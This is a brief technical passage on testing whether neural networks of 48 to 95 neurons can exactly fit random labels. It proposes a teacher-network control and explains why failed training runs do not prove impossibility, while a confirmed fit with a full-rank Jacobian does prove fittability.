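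A useful control keeps the same inputs but takes the labels from a randomly chosen network of the same width, so that an exact fit must exist. If training often fails on these labels too, its failures on random labels are weak evidence that no exact fit exists for them. The control is imperfect because labels from a network may be easier or harder to fit than random ones.

Between 48 and 95 neurons, one confirmed exact fit with a full-rank Jacobian proves that the network can fit those labels and all labels sufficiently close to them. Failed runs, however many, do not prove that an exact fit is impossible, because training may have missed it.
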